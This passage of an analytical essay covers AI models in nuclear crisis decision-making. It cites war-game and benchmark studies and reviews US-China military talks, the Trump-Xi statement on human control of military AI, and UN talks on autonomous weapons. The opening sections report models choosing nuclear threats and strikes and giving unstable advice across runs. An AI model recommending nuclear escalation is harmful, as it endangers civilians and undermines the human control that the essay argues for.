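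The games also included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents. In one, it had chosen several nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed area.

These rates are probably a poor guide to how often real crises would turn nuclear. Each model played only 14 sides, so a single result changes its rate by 7 percentage points. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made the models more likely to keep fighting.

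Models were more cautious in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, with different countries and wordings, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

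Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

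The two studies differ in design as well as size. Payne's models faced an opponent that remembered their earlier moves, while Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions that left out options such as private talks or waiting for more information. Neither study included human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 war game about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All the models tested are now old, but a commander using a newer one should still ask it the same question several times.

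Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, so American and Chinese institutes could each run them on their own military systems and compare methods for spotting unstable advice.

### Military talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officers held their yearly talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed more channels and faster ways to communicate. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) adds that they discussed how to avoid miscalculation. Neither government's published account mentions AI.

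Later that month, Chinese and US officers met in Shanghai to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had held a similar meeting in Hawaii in May and have agreed on topics for 2027. These talks are the most obvious place to add rules for uncrewed craft.

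The presidents went further in principle. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and in the other, no "major military operation" would start without a human. A drone that fired on another drone without human involvement would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

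Neither the United States nor China has explained how their understanding on human control of military AI will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A statement that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on the day of the Shenzhen summit promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The American and Chinese governments may not mean the same thing by human control. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), experts from the two countries still had no agreed glossary of AI terms in October 2025, and the American list of terms left out "meaningful human control".

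The two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to extend it to other nuclear powers and work out how to verify it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have now made some commitment of this kind.

Progress at the United Nations is slower. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The chair of the relevant committee had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty text by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). In November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to write a text but left open whether it would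 be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

### Would rivals use shared bodies during a war?

Sceptics expect governments to abandon shared bodies once they start fighting each other. China has left military calls unanswered even in crises that fell well short of war, which supports this view. In April 2017 the United States used a military line to warn Russian forces in Syria before it struck a Syrian air base. Russia responded to the strike by announcing that it would suspend the agreement that set up the line.

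But some enemies keep talking while they fight. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, aircraft and large numbers of drones. The fighting ended after Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart on a decades-old hotline between the two armies. Russia and Ukraine went further in July 2022, five months into a full-scale war, when they agreed to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN staff inspected the ships together near Istanbul until Russia left the arrangement a year later.

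Both cases involved a narrow task that each side wanted done. The governments created the grain inspections during the war, which counts against the case for building early. However, the inspections took months to negotiate. That was acceptable for grain shipments but would be far too slow to stop two automated fleets from shooting at each other.

The sceptics are probably right about joint testing and inspections of data centres, which would require a country at war to admit its enemy's experts or reveal what its AI can do. They are less convincing about military hotlines, which reveal little and help whichever side wants to stop fighting. Encounter rules would be most useful before a war, when they could prevent a mistaken first shot. Even when both sides answer, a hotline call may come too late if automated weapons do most of their damage in the first hour, so commanders would also need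 a way to order their own systems to stop firing while they talk.
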